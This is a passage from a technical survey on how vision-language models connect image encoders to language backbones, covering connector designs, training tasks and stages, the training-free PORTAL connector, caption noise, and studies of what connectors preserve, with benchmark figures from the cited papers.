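Hugging Face's Idefics2 had this limit. It could compress an image's features by a factor of 77, to 64 tokens, and *Building and better understanding vision-language models* reports that performance held up on most tasks except those that require reading a lot of text. The original Idefics2 paper, *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024), describes a partial remedy, which was to cut each image into four parts and add the whole image, giving 5 × 64 = 320 tokens. This helped most on TextVQA and DocVQA, which contain questions about text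 in photographs and scanned documents, respectively. The next model, Idefics3, replaced the resampler with patch merging.

With merging, the number of tokens grows with the image, so a page scanned at higher resolution gets more of them. An almost blank page gets as many as a full page of the same size. Merging works least well on text that is small compared with the merged square. With patches 14 pixels wide, one token covers 28 by 28 pixels, which can hold eight characters if each takes up 7 by 14 pixels. The token has to encode all eight and their order on two lines. Enlarging the page image spreads the characters over more tokens.

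A model that merges patches can still read text very well if the image has enough pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a DocVQA score of 96.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which merges patches in two-by-two blocks. The score doesn't show that merging doesn't hurt accuracy, because there is no version of the same model without merging to compare.

The visual search system V\* uses two connectors, a linear layer and a resampler, to balance detail against sequence length. According to Zhu and colleagues, when V\* finds one or two objects relevant to the question, the linear layer passes on their features in full and the resampler condenses the whole image. When it finds more than two, it uses the resampler for everything, which keeps the sequence from growing too long.

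### Cross-attention inside the backbone

In Flamingo, the image enters only through the extra attention layers inside the language model. Each of them computes

h ← h + tanh(α) · softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here h is the vector at a text position, Q comes from the text, and K and V come from the resampler's 64 vectors. The factor tanh(α) is the gate, which is zero when training starts. Flamingo follows the attention step with a small network that has its own gate.

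With cross-attention, the image takes up no positions in the text sequence, so a high-resolution picture does not lengthen the attention computation among text tokens. Builders can also freeze the whole language model, which leaves its behaviour on text without images unchanged. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision uses this design. The 11B version adds eight cross-attention layers to a 32-layer language model.

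The disadvantage is the number of new parameters, all of which start untrained. At a width of 4,096, four full matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs contain 67 million parameters, and a typical small network after them adds about 134 million. Ten such layers would have 2 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as LLaVA's MLP.

### Features from several depths

Most connectors take features from a single layer near the end of the encoder. DeepStack, a method that *DeepStack* (2024) introduced, instead adds further image features to the vectors inside the backbone. After an early layer i, the model computes

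h ← Layerᵢ(h) + xᵢ

at the positions of the image tokens, where xᵢ is another set of image features that has passed through the connector.

In the original version, the extra features come from a larger copy of the picture. A copy of 336 by 336 pixels supplies the usual 576 tokens at the input. A copy of 672 by 672 pixels supplies 2,304 more features, which the software divides into four groups of 576. It adds one group after each of the first four layers, adding each feature to a token from roughly the same place in the picture. The backbone receives 2,880 vectors, but the image takes up only 576 places in the sequence. Putting all 2,880 in the sequence would create 25 times as many pairs of image tokens in each attention layer.

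The 7B model scored 11.0 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on DocVQA and 4.2 points higher on TextVQA. Much of this gain could come from the extra pixels rather than from where the features enter the language model. Still, the model performed nearly as well as models that put all the tokens in a sequence five times as long.

Qwen3-VL uses the same mechanism for a different purpose, which is to recover visual detail that earlier encoder layers may retain but the last layer has lost. Bai and colleagues take features from three intermediate levels of the encoder, pass each set through its own merging MLP and add the results to the outputs of the first three backbone layers. The number of tokens doesn't change, but there are four merging networks instead of one, each with about 40 million parameters in Qwen3-VL-8B.

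Bai and colleagues tested DeepStack by training two versions of an internal 15-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, one with DeepStack and one without. The average score over eleven benchmarks was 76.0 with it and 74.7 without. The score rose from 89.5 to 91.1 on DocVQA and from 71.9 to 74.2 on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, but fell by 0.1 on TextVQA. The gains on documents fit the idea that the added features carry fine detail, although the report gives results from only one training run per version and no margin of error.

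The finished models may depend very little on these features, however. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gave the backbone's input and its later entry points different versions of a photograph, one with an object in red and the other with it in blue. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer to "blue" in 81 of 124 cases when only the input received the blue version, and in none when only the later entry points received it. In the original DeepStack model, by contrast, 80 of 128 answers followed the later entry points and 6 followed the input.

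Du and colleagues also replaced the later features with zeros. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about the attributes of objects went from 72.5 to 72.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The later features also helped little with documents, which might be expected to depend on them more. When the researchers reduced the resolution of document images at the input only, the intact later features recovered at most 0.03 of the 0.52 points that Qwen3-VL-8B had lost on DocVQA's scale of 0 to 1.

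These results are compatible with the gains that Bai and colleagues measured. They compared models trained with and without the extra features, which might help the rest of the network learn even if the finished model hardly needs them. The models also differed in size and training. On one artificial task, the later features mattered more in the 32B version of Qwen3-VL than in the 8B version. Blurring striped shapes at every entry point lowered both models' scores by 50 points, and restoring only the later features recovered 48 points in the 32B model but 8 in the 8B model.

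*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* describes a more elaborate variant, applied to LLaVA-1.5. It takes features from every fourth layer of the 24-layer encoder and uses learned gates to control how they enter the backbone.

### Comparisons of connector types

Comparing finished models can't show which connector is best because the models differ in too many other ways. Laurençon and colleagues therefore trained several designs on the same amount of data and averaged their scores on four benchmarks, which covered general questions, questions requiring outside knowledge, text in photographs, and captions. In some runs they froze the encoder and language model, and in others they used LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing matrices.

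| How the image enters | Encoder and language model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| At the input, without a resampler (729 tokens) | Frozen | 51.8 |
| At the input, with a resampler (64 tokens) | Frozen | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention layers | Frozen | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention layers | LoRA | 67.3 |
| At the input, with a resampler (64 tokens) | LoRA | 69.5 |

When the language model and encoder were frozen, cross-attention scored 6.4 points higher than the design with a resampler at the input. This is probably because only the new parameters could adapt, and cross-attention had more of them. It had 2 billion trainable parameters, 1.3 billion more than the input-based design, and needed 10 percent more operations to run. Once LoRA allowed the language model and encoder to adapt, the input-based design scored higher. Laurençon and colleagues could not test full training because the input-based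 design became unstable.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the first two rows. The resampler raised the score by 8.5 points while using far fewer tokens, but it also added hundreds of millions of trainable parameters to a system in which everything else was frozen. A LoRA run without a resampler would have helped separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one. In another test, the score was 71.2 with 128 tokens and 71.7 with 64, though none of the four benchmarks consisted of dense documents.

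*Honeybee* reports the opposite result for resamplers on tests of spatial understanding. With 256 tokens, a resampler averaged 45.6, a linear layer 52.6 and the C-Abstractor 56.3. With 144 tokens, the C-Abstractor was still 0.9 points above the linear layer's 52.6, while the resampler fell to 43.9. Sequence length cannot explain the resampler's deficit in the first comparison, because all three connectors produced 256 tokens. *Honeybee* attributes the deficit to the loss of local arrangement, which is a plausible cause and would affect spatial questions more than captions or general questions.

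Apple's MM1 project compared average pooling, attention pooling and the C-Abstractor in 2024. *DeepStack* reports that MM1 found no significant differences among connector types, while Zhu and colleagues cite MM1 as evidence for the C-Abstractor, which Apple adopted. Both accounts could be true if the C-Abstractor led by a small margin. Laurençon and colleagues report that MM1's scores improved with more image tokens, contrary to their own result.

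The best connector in these experiments depends on whether the backbone is trainable and on how much the task depends on small or precisely located details, so there is no general ranking. All three experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their models were trained on much less data than current ones.

### Why simple connectors became common

Many open models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Kimi-VL, now merge neighbouring patches and apply a two-layer MLP. Qwen3-VL also adds DeepStack. Learned queries are still in use. According to Du and colleagues, IBM's Granite Vision 4.1 feeds visual features into the backbone at eight points, four of which receive features from a Q-Former.

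LLaVA-1.5 did much to make simple connectors popular. Its results showed that a model could be competitive without an elaborate connector. The 7B version scored 50.0 percent on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. IDEFICS-80B, an open model built like Flamingo with billions of parameters for cross-attention, scored 36.0 percent, even though it was trained on about 354 million examples and LLaVA-1.5 on about 1.2 million. The two models also differed in their language models, instruction data and image resolution, so the gap in scores cannot be attributed to the connector alone.

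A small MLP also needs little training data. InstructBLIP's Q-Former was trained on 129 million image–text pairs, more than 200 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's connector. Most builders now train the backbone too, which lets it adapt to image tokens and leaves less work for the connector. In the experiment by Laurençon and colleagues, cross-attention lost its lead when the backbone was also trained.

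Longer contexts have made heavy compression less necessary. Qwen3-VL accepts sequences of 256,000 tokens, enough for about 200 pages at 1,225 tokens each. Merging every four visual tokens into one still greatly reduces the computation these inputs need, and it works for images of any size without a fixed limit on the number of tokens.

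## Training tasks that align the encoder with the language model

A new connector starts with random weights, so at first its image tokens are useless to the backbone. Training adjusts the connector, and usually the backbone too, until the model's text correctly reflects the picture. Most of the training tasks use the same loss.

Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, a comparison of training choices, write it as

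L(ω, ψ, θ) = −log p(target text | image, prompt)

where ω, ψ and θ are the parameters of the encoder, the connector and the backbone. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term for each target token. Tasks differ in the prompt and the target. Training stages differ in which of the three sets of parameters the optimiser may change.

| Task | Input | Target | Loss |
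|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | An image | Its caption | Next-token |
| Contrastive | A batch of images and captions | The right caption for each image | Contrastive |
| Matching | One image and one caption | "Match" or "no match" | Two-class |
| Interleaved documents | A web page with pictures in it | The text of the page | Next-token |
| Text reading | An image of some text | The same text | Next-token |
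| Box grounding | An image and a description of an object | The object's coordinates, as text | Next-token |
| Instruction tuning | An image and a question or request | The answer | Next-token |

### Captioning

Suppose the caption is "A red bus" and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22, or about 2.5. Backpropagation works back from this loss through the backbone's layers to compute how each connector parameter affects it. This works even when the backbone is frozen, because freezing only stops its own parameters from changing.

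Some words train the connector much more than others. After "A bus parked at the side of the", a language model can predict "road" without a picture, so better image tokens hardly reduce the loss on that word. Most of the training signal comes from words such as "red", which the model cannot predict from the text alone. Details that the caption leaves out provide no signal.

### BLIP-2's tasks for the Q-Former

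Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2's Q-Former on captioned images before attaching it to a language model. The Q-Former learned three tasks at once while the image encoder stayed frozen. For each task, they set which positions could exchange information through attention.

In the contrastive task, the learned queries and the caption cannot exchange information. The loss works like CLIP's, but the Q-Former produces 32 vectors for the image instead of one. The score is the highest similarity between any of these vectors and the caption's vector. If one vector represents the bus and another the street, the caption "A red bus" only has to match the first.

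In the matching task, the Q-Former receives one image and one caption, and all positions can exchange information. A small classifier scores each of the 32 outputs, and the average score gives the probability p that the image and caption belong together. The loss is −log p for a true pair and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Li and colleagues used false pairs that were hard to reject, because the model learns more from them. For a photo of a bus, a caption about a different bus is more useful than one about a sleeping dog.

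In the generation task, the Q-Former writes the caption itself. The text positions can attend to the queries but not to the encoder's features, so any information from the encoder must reach the caption through the queries.

Li and colleagues then added a linear layer and a frozen language model, and trained the connector to generate text with the usual next-token loss. The first stage took 250,000 steps and the second 80,000. LLaVA has no equivalent first stage, so its connector trains on captioning from the start.

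### Interleaved documents

A web page often contains several pictures with text between them. The model can process the page as one sequence, with image tokens where the pictures were. It is trained to predict only the text, because image tokens are not in its vocabulary. *Multimodal C4* (2023) describes a public collection of more than 100 million such pages, with 571 million images.

*MM1* (2024), Apple's study of training choices, varied the proportions of captioned images and interleaved pages, which contain several pictures and related passages. As the share of captioned images grew, the average score without examples in the prompt rose from 25.8 to 39.3 percent. Three of the eight benchmarks were captioning tests, so this increase partly reflects similarity between training and test. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the score stayed above 61 percent as long as at least half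 of the data was interleaved, and fell to 45 percent without any interleaved data. Interleaved pages probably helped here because they resemble a prompt with worked examples.

*MM1.5* (2024), the paper on Apple's next model, reports cutting the share of interleaved pages from 45 to 10 percent and raising that of plain text from 10 to 40 percent. Apple compared mixtures after instruction tuning, rather than before it as with MM1, and the new mixture did better on most tasks.

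### Text reading and box grounding

Captions rarely depend on exact spelling, so builders add tasks in which the target is the text in the image. Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, use a particularly clean version. Software prints a sentence s as an image, and the connector learns to make a frozen language model reproduce it:

L(ψ) = average over s of −log p(s | connector(encoder(image of s)))

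The picture and the target come from the same sentence, so the target is always complete and correct. The same method works with synthetic speech. But printed sentences are easier to read than shop signs in photographs, so this task alone would not prepare a model to read such signs.

Box grounding trains a model to locate objects. In an example from Karamcheti and colleagues, the description is "Guy in white shirt" and the target is [0.39, 0.15, 0.7, 0.79]. These numbers give the edges of a box as fractions of the image's width and height, so in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, the box runs from pixel 390 to pixel 700.

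The backbone writes the coordinates as ordinary tokens, and the loss does not measure how far they are from the correct ones. If the correct value is 0.39 and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 0.40 has two wrong digits and 0.89 has only one, although 0.40 is much closer. The task can still help. When Liu and colleagues added questions about image regions to LLaVA-1.5's training data, its score on the perception test MME rose from 1,378 to 1,427 out of 2,000. Its GQA score rose only from 50.0 to 50.3 percent.

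### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains the model on the kinds of requests that users make. The model receives an image and a question, and the loss covers only the answer. LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples include generated conversations, questions from standard datasets, tasks that involve reading text in images or matching descriptions to bounding boxes, and some conversations without images.

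These sources call for answers of very different lengths, and a model trained on them can give answers of the wrong length. When Liu and colleagues asked InstructBLIP whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it answered only "yes". They attribute this to training prompts that did not specify the form of the answer and to keeping the language model frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, they added a request for a single word or phrase to short-answer questions. This raised the MME score from 1,197 to 1,324 and left the GQA score almost unchanged. Some of the improvement from instruction tuning therefore comes from learning how to phrase an answer rather than from better use of the image.

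### Training stages and frozen parts

LLaVA-1.5 has two stages.

| | Connector training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 558,000 captioned images | 665,000 instructions |
| Encoder | Frozen | Frozen |
| Connector | Trained | Trained |
| Backbone | Frozen | Trained |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Steps | About 2,200 | About 5,200 |
| Time on eight A100 processors | About 6 hours | About 20 hours |

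The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. It is 50 times smaller in the second stage, which helps preserve what the backbone learned from text.

Ma and colleagues list 21 two-stage training recipes for early models, published up to 2024. Fifteen train only the connector in the first stage, and only two train the encoder in the second. *The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, notes that MiniGPT-4 trained only its connecting linear layer in both stages.

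Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2026) also begin by training only the connectors, using printed and spoken sentences. In the second stage, they freeze the connectors as well and train only small LoRA additions to the language model. The model receives each question as text, as speech and as an image of printed text, always with the same target answer. Their aim is a better text model, so they discard the encoders and connectors afterwards. Other developers, such as those of Kimi K3, freeze much less.

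Studies disagree about whether to freeze the encoder during instruction tuning. Karamcheti and colleagues found that training it made results significantly worse, especially on box grounding. *Cambrian-1* (2024), a study of 23 encoders, instead found that training it helped on nearly all types of benchmark. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that their data may have been too small and not varied enough. Another possible cause is that training on text prediction does little to preserve fine visual detail in the encoder's output.

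### How many captions the connector needs

Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) tested what the first stage contributes in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*. They trained connectors on different shares of LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 captions, then gave every model the same instruction tuning. They used a backbone with 1.4 billion parameters to limit compute. The table gives the average over 16 benchmarks and the scores on two reading tests.

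| Share of the captions | Average | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 17.0 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 33.6 | 14.2 |
| 50% | 38.6 | 35.5 | 15.4 |
| 100% | 38.2 | 35.7 | 15.7 |

Training on a tenth of the captions, or about 56,000, produced 85 percent of the gain in the average score, and training on a fifth produced 93 percent. For document reading, the first tenth produced only 62 percent of the gain. A different set of 1.2 million captions did no better, and the average score peaked at 38.1 with 40 percent of that set. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

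### Averaging two connectors

If captions taught the connector one precise translation from image features to language, two connectors trained on different captions should be hard to combine. Gröger and colleagues trained one on each caption set, starting from the same random parameters, and blended them:

W = (1 − α) W_A + α W_B

They tried values of α from 0 to 1 with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone, again followed by instruction tuning. Every blend had a higher average score than either original connector, and the equal blend scored highest.

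Two connectors trained on the same captions from different random starts could not be combined by averaging their weights. Each scored about 80 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated caption agrees with human ones, but their equal average scored 0.7. The order of the hidden units in a two-layer network is arbitrary, so the seventh unit may respond to red areas in one connector and to vertical edges in the other. Averaging the two produces a unit that detects neither well. When connectors start from the same weights, their units tend to keep the same roles.

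The collapse is larger than one would expect. Gröger and colleagues say every blend received the same instruction tuning, and in their other experiments even a random connector recovered most of its performance after that stage. They also measured the two pairs differently, using 16 benchmarks for one and captioning for the other. The results suggest that many connectors work about equally well, and that the random start largely determines which kind training produces.

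### PORTAL, a connector without training

If many connectors will do, it may be possible to calculate one. Gröger and colleagues' method, PORTAL, uses 1,024 images without captions and the backbone's table of token embeddings. For the image features and for the embeddings, it computes the mean and the principal directions, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. It also computes the spread, or standard deviation, along each direction. The first layer of the connector is then W₁x + b₁, with

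W₁ = V_t diag(σ_t / σ_s) V_sᵀ

b₁ = μ_t − W₁μ_s

The subscript s marks the source (the image features) and t the target (the token embeddings). The columns of V_s and V_t are the first 512 principal directions of each, σ contains the spreads along those directions, and μ is the mean. From right to left, V_sᵀ projects an image feature onto the source's principal directions, the diagonal matrix rescales each coordinate, and V_t combines the results into a vector of the backbone's width.

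In one dimension, suppose the source has mean 2 and spread 0.5, and the target has mean 0 and spread 0.02. Then W₁ = 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and b₁ = 0 − 0.04 × 2 = −0.08. An input of 2.5, which is one spread above the source mean, becomes 0.04 × 2.5 − 0.08 = 0.02, one spread above the target mean. The GELU function, applied next, roughly halves numbers this close to zero, so its output is about 0.01, which the second layer leaves unchanged.

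PORTAL pairs directions only by rank. It maps the direction in which image features vary most to the one in which token embeddings vary most, whatever the two represent. The calculation doesn't link a picture of a bus to the word "bus", so the model has to learn that link during instruction tuning.

Gröger and colleagues compared PORTAL with a connector trained on all 558,000 captions and with a random connector. All the models then had the same instruction tuning. The first three score columns are averages over the 16 benchmarks, and the last covers the four benchmarks on text and charts.

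| Backbone and encoder | Trained | Random | PORTAL | PORTAL's text and chart score, relative to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 97% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 1B, CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 104% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 112% |
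| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 121% |

PORTAL beat the trained connector in the last three rows, but the trained connector was easy to beat there because training on captions had made it hardly better than a random one. In the first four rows, where training on captions raised the average by 3.1 to 8.5 points, PORTAL scored 0.3 to 1.6 points below the trained connector.

PORTAL also fell short on text and charts in those four rows. Gröger and colleagues suggest that means and spreads do not capture how characters are arranged, which fits the slow improvement on DocVQA in the first experiment. More instruction data may remove this deficit. In a test with 3.2 million instruction examples, nearly five times as many, PORTAL scored 1.2 points higher than the trained connector on text and charts.

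PORTAL can also be the starting point for ordinary connector training. With Vicuna and CLIP, a connector that started from PORTAL and was trained on about 4,000 captions matched the one trained on 558,000.

It is less clear why PORTAL works. The backbones normalize the length of each vector before computing attention scores, so Gröger and colleagues argue that the spread of directions among the image tokens is what matters. They prove that for independent vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ,

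|Var(cosine) − 1/d| ≤ 2κ + κ² + κ⁴, where d = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The cosine is between two random vectors, and d is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. κ measures how much the vectors' squared lengths vary. If all lengths are equal, κ is zero and the covariance, which PORTAL copies, fully determines the spread. Real image tokens vary too much in length for the bound to be useful, so the researchers measured the standard deviation of the cosine directly. It was 0.23 for CLIP's features, about 0.10 after PORTAL and about 0.06 for the token embeddings.

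But trained connectors left this value between 0.22 and 0.24, almost where it started, and worked about as well. Image tokens therefore don't need to resemble token embeddings in this respect. This fits the broader idea that very different connectors can be good starting points for joint training. Gröger and colleagues present that idea as the simplest reading of their data, though not the only one.

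### Why earlier studies disagreed

Karamcheti and colleagues reported in 2024 that connector training was unnecessary. They used LLaVA-1.5's components and data but began instruction tuning with a randomly initialized connector. Overall performance on twelve benchmarks improved significantly, and training cost 20 to 25 percent less. *Cambrian-1*, however, reports that training the connector first improved its models, and that 1.2 million examples generally helped more than 0.5 million, although results on knowledge questions were mixed.

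*MM1* is often cited in this debate because it found that the type of connector had little effect. But it trained all parts of its final models together during multimodal pretraining, with no connector-only stage, so those models don't show whether such a stage helps.

Gröger and colleagues argue that the three findings are compatible. They think builders can skip the first stage if the initial connector already produces usable tokens, and that more captions help only until it does. Their results support part of this. With Vicuna, a random connector lowered performance by 8.5 points with SigLIP but only 3.1 with CLIP, so the benefit depends on the encoder. Karamcheti and colleagues tested connector training only with CLIP, whereas *Cambrian-1* covers 23 encoders, including some trained without captions.

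Two conflicts remain. First, both groups tested Vicuna 7B with CLIP, but Karamcheti and colleagues found an improvement while Gröger and colleagues measured a loss of 3.1 points. The benchmarks may explain part of this difference, since only Karamcheti and colleagues included box grounding, but the training software also differed. Second, *Cambrian-1*'s scores kept rising between 0.5 and 1.2 million examples, well beyond the point where Gröger and colleagues' scores levelled off.

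In all of these studies, the connector and the backbone train together at some point, so the experiments measure how much of an early advantage survives joint training. They provide little evidence about models such as the original BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, whose backbones stay frozen, leaving the connector to do all of the adapting.

### How faults in the data become faults in the model

Many training captions are short and uninformative. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* compares a LLaVA caption set, collected from the web, with the PixMo set made for the Molmo models. The LLaVA captions average 9.8 words, compared with 169 for PixMo. One LLaVA caption is "front panel bracket cover for suzuki". Training on it rewards the model for identifying the part but not for describing its colour, shape or position.

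Detailed captions can cause a different problem by teaching the model to hallucinate, even when every caption is correct. Suppose a caption mentions "a route 38 bus", but the digits disappeared when the software scaled the picture down. The loss still penalises the model for not writing "38". If 60 of 100 such captions contain "38" and the other 40 contain "36", the loss is lowest when the model gives "38" a probability of 0.6 in every case. The model will then usually output a route number that its input doesn't contain.

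False captions add to the problem, and they are common because models now write many captions. The 558,000 captions used to train LLaVA-1.5's connector came from BLIP, an earlier captioning model. *FarSLIP* (2025), a study of satellite images, reports a manual check of 200 machine-written samples that found errors in 12 percent of the short captions and 20 percent of the long ones. Wrong counts were the most frequent mistake. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) also reports errors in colour, position and specific features. It traces some of them to the language prior, as when a caption says that the envelopes in a picture are probably for mailing.

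Longer captions leave out less but give the captioning model more chances to make mistakes. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found that two models named objects that weren't in the image more often in long captions than in short ones.

Builders can filter out some caption errors. For BLIP-2, Li and colleagues generated ten captions per web image, used CLIP to rank them and the original caption, and kept the best two. This removes captions about the wrong subject, but CLIP is weak at counting and orientation, so a caption with the wrong number of dogs may well pass.

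Better captions improve benchmark scores. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models on the same images, paired with either the original web page descriptions or new machine-written captions. The new captions raised performance by at least 6.2 percent across 15 tasks. They were designed to contain more knowledge and fewer errors, so the gain cannot be attributed to accuracy alone.

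Models learn rare categories less well even when every caption is accurate. A bird species that appears in 20 of 558,000 captions will appear in only about two captions in a random tenth of them. If the model never learned to name that species, its average scores on common objects would hardly change. The early plateau that Gröger and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that 56,000 captions are enough for rare things. Liu and colleagues could remove up to 75 percent of LLaVA's training mixture without a significant drop in performance, and the same caution applies to that result.

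Gröger and colleagues also tested hallucination, using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. PORTAL, which in effect removes captions from connector training, scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than the connector trained on captions in all seven combinations. In this recipe, training the connector on captions did not reduce object hallucination and may have slightly increased it. The study did not vary the quality of the captions.

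The instruction data probably matter more. According to Liu and colleagues, the first LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions because its training data lacked such questions. LLaVA-1.5, whose data included short-answer question sets, scored 84.2 on the hardest part of POPE, compared with 70.1 for the first LLaVA. The newer model also had a higher input resolution and a different connector, so the data may account for only part of the improvement.

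## What the connector changes in the image features

A connector can lose a detail of the image or keep it in a form that the backbone can't use. Training the backbone further could help only in the second case. Many studies measure how much the connector rearranges the image vectors, but rearrangement alone doesn't show whether a detail was lost or is only unusable.

Suppose an encoder described each photograph with only two numbers, one from 0 to 100 for the type of scene and one from 0 to 1 for the route number. A connector that multiplies the second number by 1,000 moves nearby photographs far apart, but dividing by 1,000 recovers the original numbers. A connector that sets the second number to zero leaves almost every photograph with the same neighbours but erases the route number.

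### Neighbours before and after the connector

Li and colleagues compared the image vectors on either side of the connector in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They averaged each image's features into one vector and listed its k nearest neighbours among the other images. They then did the same with the image tokens. The neighbour-overlap ratio is

R = (number of images on both lists) / k

R is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that stay the same after the connector, so if two of three stay, R is 0.67. On three sets of images, about half of the neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only a little over 10 percent did in Qwen2.5-VL. That is still well above chance in the set of 10,000 images, where two unrelated lists of 100 neighbours would share about 1 percent.

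The ratio also depends on how one computes it. For LLaVA with k = 10, it was 0.55 with averaged vectors, 0.49 with the full arrays of features, and 0.38 with the full arrays normalized and compared by inner product.

To test whether the rearrangement does harm, Li and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, they searched for the most similar others, without training on the task. Recall at 1 (R@1) is the percentage of searches in which the top result shows the same species, and recall at 5 (R@5) is the percentage in which at least one of the top five results does.

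| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (k = 100) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| R@1 before the connector | 8.3 | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| R@1 after the connector | 6.2 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| R@5 before the connector | 21.8 | 30.8 | 11.7 |
| R@5 after the connector | 17.2 | 25.3 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, yet its retrieval improved. A connector can't add information about the image, so the information that separates the species must already have been in the features, even though plain distances between them did not reflect it. So a low overlap ratio is poor evidence that the connector lost information.

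The size of the improvement depends on the measure of similarity. With inner products instead of distances, Qwen2.5-VL's R@1 rose only from 6.8 to 8.3. Li and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from merging patches and from further training the encoder together with the rest of the model. Such training rewards correct text but doesn't require distances between the encoder's raw features to reflect similarity.

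LLaVA and Idefics2 may score lower after the connector because it loses information, or because it arranges the same information in a way that is harder to use. Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours did slightly better in retrieval. The rank correlation was about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 for Idefics2.

### Reconstructing the features

A more direct test is to try to undo the connector with a reconstruction network, as Li and colleagues did for the photograph with the question "What is the fifth number?" They trained one such network, f, for each model. The loss for a patch with encoder feature z is the squared distance

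‖z − f(image tokens)‖²

A low loss shows that the tokens still contain the information in the feature, but a high loss may mean only that f learned poorly.

The average loss on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. These figures are hard to compare. The researchers normalized the features with their mean and standard deviation, so a network that returned the average feature for every image should score about 1, if the loss is averaged over the individual numbers in the features. Qwen2.5-VL's loss was 1.069 on all five image sets for which the paper reports it. The bird test shows that its tokens contain a good deal about the image, so its reconstruction network had probably learned almost nothing.

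The loss also depends on the type of network used. For LLaVA, a small multilayer perceptron reached a loss of 0.050 on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, while a larger transformer given the same tokens reached 0.237. Li and colleagues used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so part of the higher loss for those models may come from the network rather than the connector.

Comparisons within one model are more informative because the network stays the same. The photographs by blind and low-vision people come with masks that mark the region containing the answer. LLaVA answered less accurately when the loss in that region was high, and slightly more accurately when the loss elsewhere was high. Idefics2 did worse with high loss in either place, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. LLaVA and Idefics2 also wrote worse captions for images with high loss. On CIDEr, which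 measures agreement with human captions, LLaVA scored 74 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest loss and 87 on the quarter with the lowest, while Idefics2 scored 41 and 66.

These results link high-loss patches to wrong answers but do not show that the connector caused the errors. A small, blurred digit may be hard to reconstruct and also hard for the encoder or backbone to recognize. Li and colleagues did not restore the lost detail in those patches to see whether the answers changed, which would have been a stronger test.

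### Usable information in LLaVA

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured something closer to what a backbone needs. They asked how well a simple classifier could predict a label Y, such as the type of object, from the features. In plain notation:

usable information = H(Y) − lowest average of −log p(Y | features)

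H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the image, and the "lowest average" is the loss of the best classifier of the permitted kind. Processing cannot increase information in the ordinary sense, but it can increase usable information by putting a detail into a form that a simple classifier can use. That would explain Qwen2.5-VL's better bird retrieval.

Jing and colleagues trained linear probes on image features from before and after LLaVA-13B's connector. Accuracy fell from 96.3 to 96.2 percent on CIFAR-10, from 81.8 to 81.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 72.0 to 70.8 on ImageNet, three standard sets of labelled images. So probes can identify the kind of object almost as well after LLaVA's connector as before it, even though the connector changes about half of an image's neighbours. The test doesn't cover details such as small print or an object's position, which a connector could lose while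 keeping the category.

The same study found that the image tokens hardly resemble the words that describe the image. The average cosine similarity between an image's projected features and the embedding of its caption was 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the model and the captions. These values are barely above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero.

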